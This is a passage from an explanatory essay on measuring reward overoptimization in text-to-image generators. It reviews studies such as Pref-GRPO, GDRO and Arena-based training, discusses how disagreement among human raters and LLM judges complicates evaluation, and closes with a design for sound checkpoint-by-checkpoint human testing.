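Judges are less likely to disagree about overoptimization when the images are severely damaged. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during training on HPSv2, the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, pushed images towards an unnatural dark style. Most people would probably dislike the final images from either run. But partway through the HPSv2 run, someone who enjoys vivid colours might have thought the images were improving, while someone who prefers muted ones already thought they were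 getting worse.

*Pref-GRPO* traces these failures to a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the generator makes several images, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's spread. When the scores are nearly equal, the spread is tiny, so the division turns small differences into strong training signals.

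This could also magnify a slim majority's taste. Suppose a group has two images and the reward model scores one 0.08 points above the other, which the Bradley-Terry formula translates into a 52% chance of being preferred. GRPO would push the generator towards that image as hard as if the gap were 2.2 points, or a 90% chance. Over many steps, a preference that splits people almost evenly could come to dominate the images. *Pref-GRPO* doesn't make this argument about disagreement, but it follows from the arithmetic.

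### Images tuned to the viewer or to someone else

Maerten and colleagues compared how much people liked images optimized for their own taste, for other people's taste and for two consensus scores, HPSv3 and Q-Align. As in their other tests, a language model repeatedly rewrote each of 18 prompts to raise the resulting image's score. To score images for individual taste, they used their personalized model, PAMELA, set to the taste of one of six people whose ratings were in its training data.

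Viewers then saw two images side by side, without knowing how they had been made, and picked the one they preferred. This produced 7,650 comparisons. Maerten and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them and reported the scores on an Elo scale, the system used to rate chess players. The paper doesn't state the scale's constant. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the expected win rate is:

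win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Images | Elo score | Expected win rate against the unoptimized image |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, tuned to other people | 1038 | 53% |
| Unoptimized | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Images tuned to the viewer would beat those tuned to other people about 54% of the time. This small advantage makes up 27 of the 49 points that personal tuning gained over the unoptimized image. The choice of judge therefore affected how successful the optimization looked, but it didn't reverse the verdict, since images tuned to one person also pleased the others slightly more than the originals did.

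Optimizing for the consensus scores made the images less popular. Viewers would choose the unoptimized image over HPSv3's about 58% of the time and over Q-Align's about 63% of the time. Yet HPSv3 has some ability to predict the taste of these viewers, or at least of people like them. It ordered 64.3% of image pairs correctly in the earlier test on new raters. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, in which a scorer does fairly well on ordinary images but picks unpopular ones when someone searches for its highest scores. However, the study measured only the end of the search, so it can't show whether the images improved at first.

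Maerten and colleagues were also testing their own model, PAMELA, and the choice of people favoured it. PAMELA had learned from the six people's ratings, while HPSv3 had learned from the ratings of other people, many of them selected because they agreed with professional artists. Those raters might have liked HPSv3's images more, but Maerten and colleagues did not ask them.

The paper gives no results for individual viewers, so it can't show whether HPSv3 made the images worse for everyone. The 58% could mean that all six people chose the original image slightly more often than not. It could also mean that four of them chose it 75% of the time and the other two only 24% of the time. Those two would then have good reason to call HPSv3's optimization a success.

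It is also unclear how many people took part. Each prompt seems to have had nine versions: six personal ones, two from the consensus scores and the original. If viewers compared every version with every other, there were 648 pairs across the 18 prompts, with almost 12 judgements per pair. If the six people made all the judgements, each judged most pairs twice, and the data could be used to measure how consistent they were, which wouldn't be possible if about twelve people judged each pair once. The paper reports no repeat rate and doesn't state whether its confidence intervals allow for the small number of people.

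These results concern optimization through the prompt, which leaves the generator unchanged, and each search covered at most 100 images. Fine-tuning can move a generator much further from its starting point, so the losses might be larger or take a different form.

Rewriting the prompt can also change its subject. The language model was instructed to keep the original content, but for one of the six people it turned a prompt about plants on raw concrete walls into one about a city street at sunset. Viewers who simply liked the street would vote for that image, but someone who had asked for the wall might not.

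### People judging successive checkpoints

People need to judge several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the generator from different points in training, to find where the gold score peaks. Many studies skip this step. Jin and colleagues tracked their reward through 10,000 training iterations, but their annotators compared only the optimized generator with the original, on 400 prompts. The optimized generator won by a large margin, though an earlier checkpoint may have been even better.

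In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to draw legible writing, using text-recognition software as the reward. The original generator scored 0.58 out of 1. They took two checkpoints from Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement learning method, with rewards of 0.87 and, later in training, 0.95, and one from their own method, GDRO, with a reward of 0.87. For each of 20 sets of images, 21 people picked the best on text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie between the three trained generators.

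| Generator | Text accuracy | Match to the prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO, reward 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, reward 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, reward 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

As Flow-GRPO's reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95, its share of the quality votes fell by more than half, but its share of the votes for text accuracy didn't fall. Most people saw no difference in accuracy among the trained generators. Wang and colleagues explain that the software sometimes failed to read slanted writing that people could read. Flow-GRPO therefore made the letters larger and straighter until they crowded out the rest of the picture. Someone who needs only a readable sign might not mind this, but someone who wants a detailed map with a title would.

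The comparison with the original generator is less clear, because the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints probably took votes from each other. Together they received 26.0% of the quality votes, still below the original's 33.1%. But they received 26.4% of the votes for matching the prompt, almost the same as the original's 26.7%. Comparing each checkpoint directly with the original would have avoided this problem.

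Wang and colleagues report only pooled votes. Their percentages correspond to 420 votes per question, 20 from each of 21 people, and the later Flow-GRPO checkpoint won 34 of the votes for quality. If nearly everyone contributed one or two of those votes, the images probably got worse for everybody. But the votes could also have come from two people who liked the big lettering and each chose that checkpoint's images 17 times out of 20. Those two would then have had a different gold standard from the other nineteen.

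The question that raters answer can matter as much as who they are. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on their own reward greatly improved how well images matched their prompts but reduced image quality. They suspected this happened because the annotators whose labels they used to tune the reward had mainly judged the match to the prompt. The training worked if judged by that match, but went too far if judged by quality. Kim and colleagues also used the reward model's scores, not human judgments, to decide when to stop, choosing the earliest checkpoint where the largest number of images outscored the original model's.

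Ban and colleagues collected votes from a much larger group, the visitors to Arena, a website that ranks AI models through blind comparisons. The visitors judged versions of FLUX.2-dev from different stages of a training recipe. The original scored 1,133 on an Elo scale, the first trained version 1,190 and the final one 1,202. The final version's lead over the original corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. The final version averages the parameters of two separately trained ones, so the scores don't show where either training run peaked.

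The Arena result is also weak evidence about people who don't use the site. Ban and colleagues trained one of their two preference reward models on about 5 million Arena votes, so the people who judged the result came from the same population whose votes trained the model. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs Arena. They report one score per generator, with no breakdown by voter.

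### Can another model replace the raters?

Zhang and colleagues turned the usual check for overoptimization, scoring with a second reward model, into a measure called cross-reward generalization. They plotted the second model's score against the score used in training, and took a fall or a slow rise in the second model's score as a sign of overoptimization.

The check can catch a fault that only the second reward model detects. But if both are consensus reward models, the check still relies on the assumption that everyone has the same taste. In the two-group example, suppose three-quarters of the raters behind the second model belong to group 1. Even if the model measured the raters' average perfectly, its score would rise until d = 3.5. By then group 2 would have lost more than half of its gain without the check detecting a problem.

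The two models are also not always independent. PickScore and HPSv3 both trained on Pick-a-Pic, so if a developer optimizes a generator for PickScore and checks it with HPSv3, some of the same people's choices shaped both the reward and the check.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and see overoptimization where there is none. If training on PickScore lowers the ImageReward score, the generator may be exploiting a flaw in PickScore, or it may just be matching the preferences of the prompt authors whose choices trained PickScore instead of those of the hired raters whose judgments trained ImageReward. A slow rise in the ImageReward score is even weaker evidence of overoptimization, because two models that reward different qualities will rarely give scores that rise at the same rate.

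Wang and colleagues tried to combine the original reward with a second opinion. Having confirmed with people that Flow-GRPO's images had deteriorated, they used UnifiedReward to score the images from 1 to 5 for match to the prompt, coherence and style. They then averaged the three scores and calculated a "corrected score":

corrected score = text reward × (average UnifiedReward score − 3) + 0.2

The corrected score was 0.449 for the original generator, 0.548 for the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint and 0.481 for the later one. The drop between the two checkpoints indicates that Flow-GRPO went too far between them, as the human votes for quality did. But both checkpoints still scored higher than the original, while people gave the original more votes for quality than the two combined.

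The decline between the checkpoints also depends on the formula subtracting 3. Wang and colleagues chose that number because the averages mostly fall between 3 and 4. If they had subtracted 2, the later checkpoint would have scored slightly higher than the earlier one, and the score would not have shown overoptimization. For a second task, which rewards drawing the right objects, they left the prompt-match score out of the average because it kept rising while the images lost detail. These choices are reasonable, but they are human judgments that affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score doesn't capture the problem precisely.

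General-purpose language models that can view images are another substitute. Ban and colleagues saved checkpoints at steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each one with the original generator on 1,000 prompts, and reported the best checkpoint. They then had GPT-5.4 judge as well, and the two judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions. For one version of a second generator, Ideogram 4, Gemini preferred the trained model's images to the original's 40.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4 preferred them 57.9% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

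According to Gemini, that training made Ideogram 4 worse, and only adding a penalty for unrequested content made it better than the original. According to GPT-5.4, the generator had already improved before the penalty was added. Neither judge is obviously right, and Ban and colleagues didn't ask people about the version without the penalty.

A personalized reward model such as PAMELA could show where people might disagree. A developer could run it on images from each checkpoint for many different users and look for those whose predicted ratings start to fall early. This would take little effort and could suggest which people to recruit for a test with human raters. It couldn't establish whether people actually disagree, because predicted ratings are another proxy.

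### What a sound test would report

A sound test would use several checkpoints from a single training run and report the proxy reward at each one. Without the proxy reward, a drop in human ratings might just mean that the training failed. Raters should compare each checkpoint with the unoptimized generator, to see whether training helped at all, and with the previous checkpoint, to see whether the latest stretch of training helped.

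So that readers can tell whose ratings fell, the report should say who the raters were, how the researchers recruited them, and whether anyone was excluded for disagreeing with a reference panel. It should also say whether the raters had written the prompts, whether they could see them, and what they were instructed to do when beauty and faithfulness to the prompt conflicted.

Several people should rate each pair. If ten people judge the same pair and all prefer the image from the earlier checkpoint, the later image is probably worse for most people. If they split six to four, it may be worse only for some. One rating on each of ten different pairs can't distinguish these cases. Raters should also see the images in sets, as Kim and colleagues did with groups of four, so that they can notice repetition.

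If a group of raters used to prefer each new checkpoint to the one before but now splits evenly, having its members judge some of the pairs again would help show whether they have become indifferent or divided.

Researchers who compare results by group should choose the groups before looking at the votes on optimized images. If they search through 20 groups afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group's votes will seem to have declined by chance. Age and nationality may not be the most useful groupings, since demographics explained little of the private taste in PAMELA. It would be better to have raters judge ordinary images first, group them by what they liked, and then test whether those groups respond differently to the optimized images.

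Results for individuals are harder to obtain. If a person casts 20 votes, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, the win rate estimated from those votes has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to tell which of two checkpoints is better for that person. A statistical model fitted to everyone's votes could still estimate how much the peak varies from person to person, even if it couldn't locate each person's peak precisely.

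About 400 votes per group on each pairing would reduce the margin of error to five points, if they came from enough different people and prompts. Comparing each of five checkpoints with the original and with the checkpoint before it takes nine pairings, because the first checkpoint's predecessor is the original. Two groups would need about 7,200 votes, slightly fewer than Maerten and colleagues collected, plus any repeats.
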